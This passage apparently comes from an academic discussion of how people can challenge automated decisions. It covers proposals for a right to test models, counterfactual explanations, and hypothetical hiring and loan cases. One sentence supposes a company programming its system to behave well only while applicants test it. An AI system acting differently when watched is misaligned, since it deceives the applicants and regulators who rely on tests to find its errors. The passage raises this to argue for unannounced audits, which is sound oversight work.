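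The study's evidence on explanations is weaker still. About 94% of challengers with access succeeded, whether they had received a detailed explanation or none, so an explanation had little room to make a difference. All four challengers with a detailed explanation and no access failed, but four cases are too few to support a general conclusion. Stewart instead argues for access on grounds of fairness, saying that people should lose because the evidence is against them rather than because they couldn't get any.

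The proposed remedy is a right to test the system that made the decision. After a refusal, a person would have 30 days to request access and could then submit up to 50 altered copies of their own input to the same version of the model. In Stewart's hypothetical example, a hiring system scores a 58-year-old applicant at 0.42, below its threshold of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference in an appeal, but the test result wouldn't automatically reverse the rejection. Regulators would also need to run unannounced tests, because a company could program its system to behave well only while applicants are testing it.

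### A qualified defence of counterfactuals

Huang and Grote view counterfactuals more favourably than Freiesleben and colleagues do, partly because they set a lower standard. For Huang and Grote, information supports a challenge if it reveals a possibility of error serious enough to trigger a review. Freiesleben and colleagues require grounds for reversing the decision. An error in cases similar to the applicant's might justify a review without providing those grounds.

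Counterfactuals are most useful for challenging discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can justify a demand for review on its own, even if race was not the main reason for the rejection and some smaller change would also have led to an interview. An attribution that ranked race fifth could hide this. But counterfactuals chosen to give advice rarely help with a challenge, because they leave out features people can't change. A challenge may also require checking many counterfactuals, because a model might favour white men without favouring white applicants or men in general. Five yes-or-no characteristics can be changed in 31 different combinations.

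Counterfactual explanations are much less useful for catching wrong data. Huang and Grote describe a bank that refuses a mortgage applicant because it recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. A counterfactual would expose the mistake only if it happened to name that ratio and the value required. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should ask applicants to confirm their records and rerun the model if anything was wrong.

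For other errors, Huang and Grote recommend letting people choose a limited number of counterfactuals themselves, so that the decision-maker can't pick only convenient ones. The limit protects other people's data and makes the model harder to copy. They would also provide case workers who know the law and the system, since most people won't know which changes are worth testing. They accept that this would be expensive and leave open how much expense is reasonable.

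A case worker helping the loan applicant would start with her file, which shows the repaid loan without any query. One query with her real debt of $14,000 then returns 55. The applicant can use that result to ask the lender to reverse the refusal now, without paying off anything.
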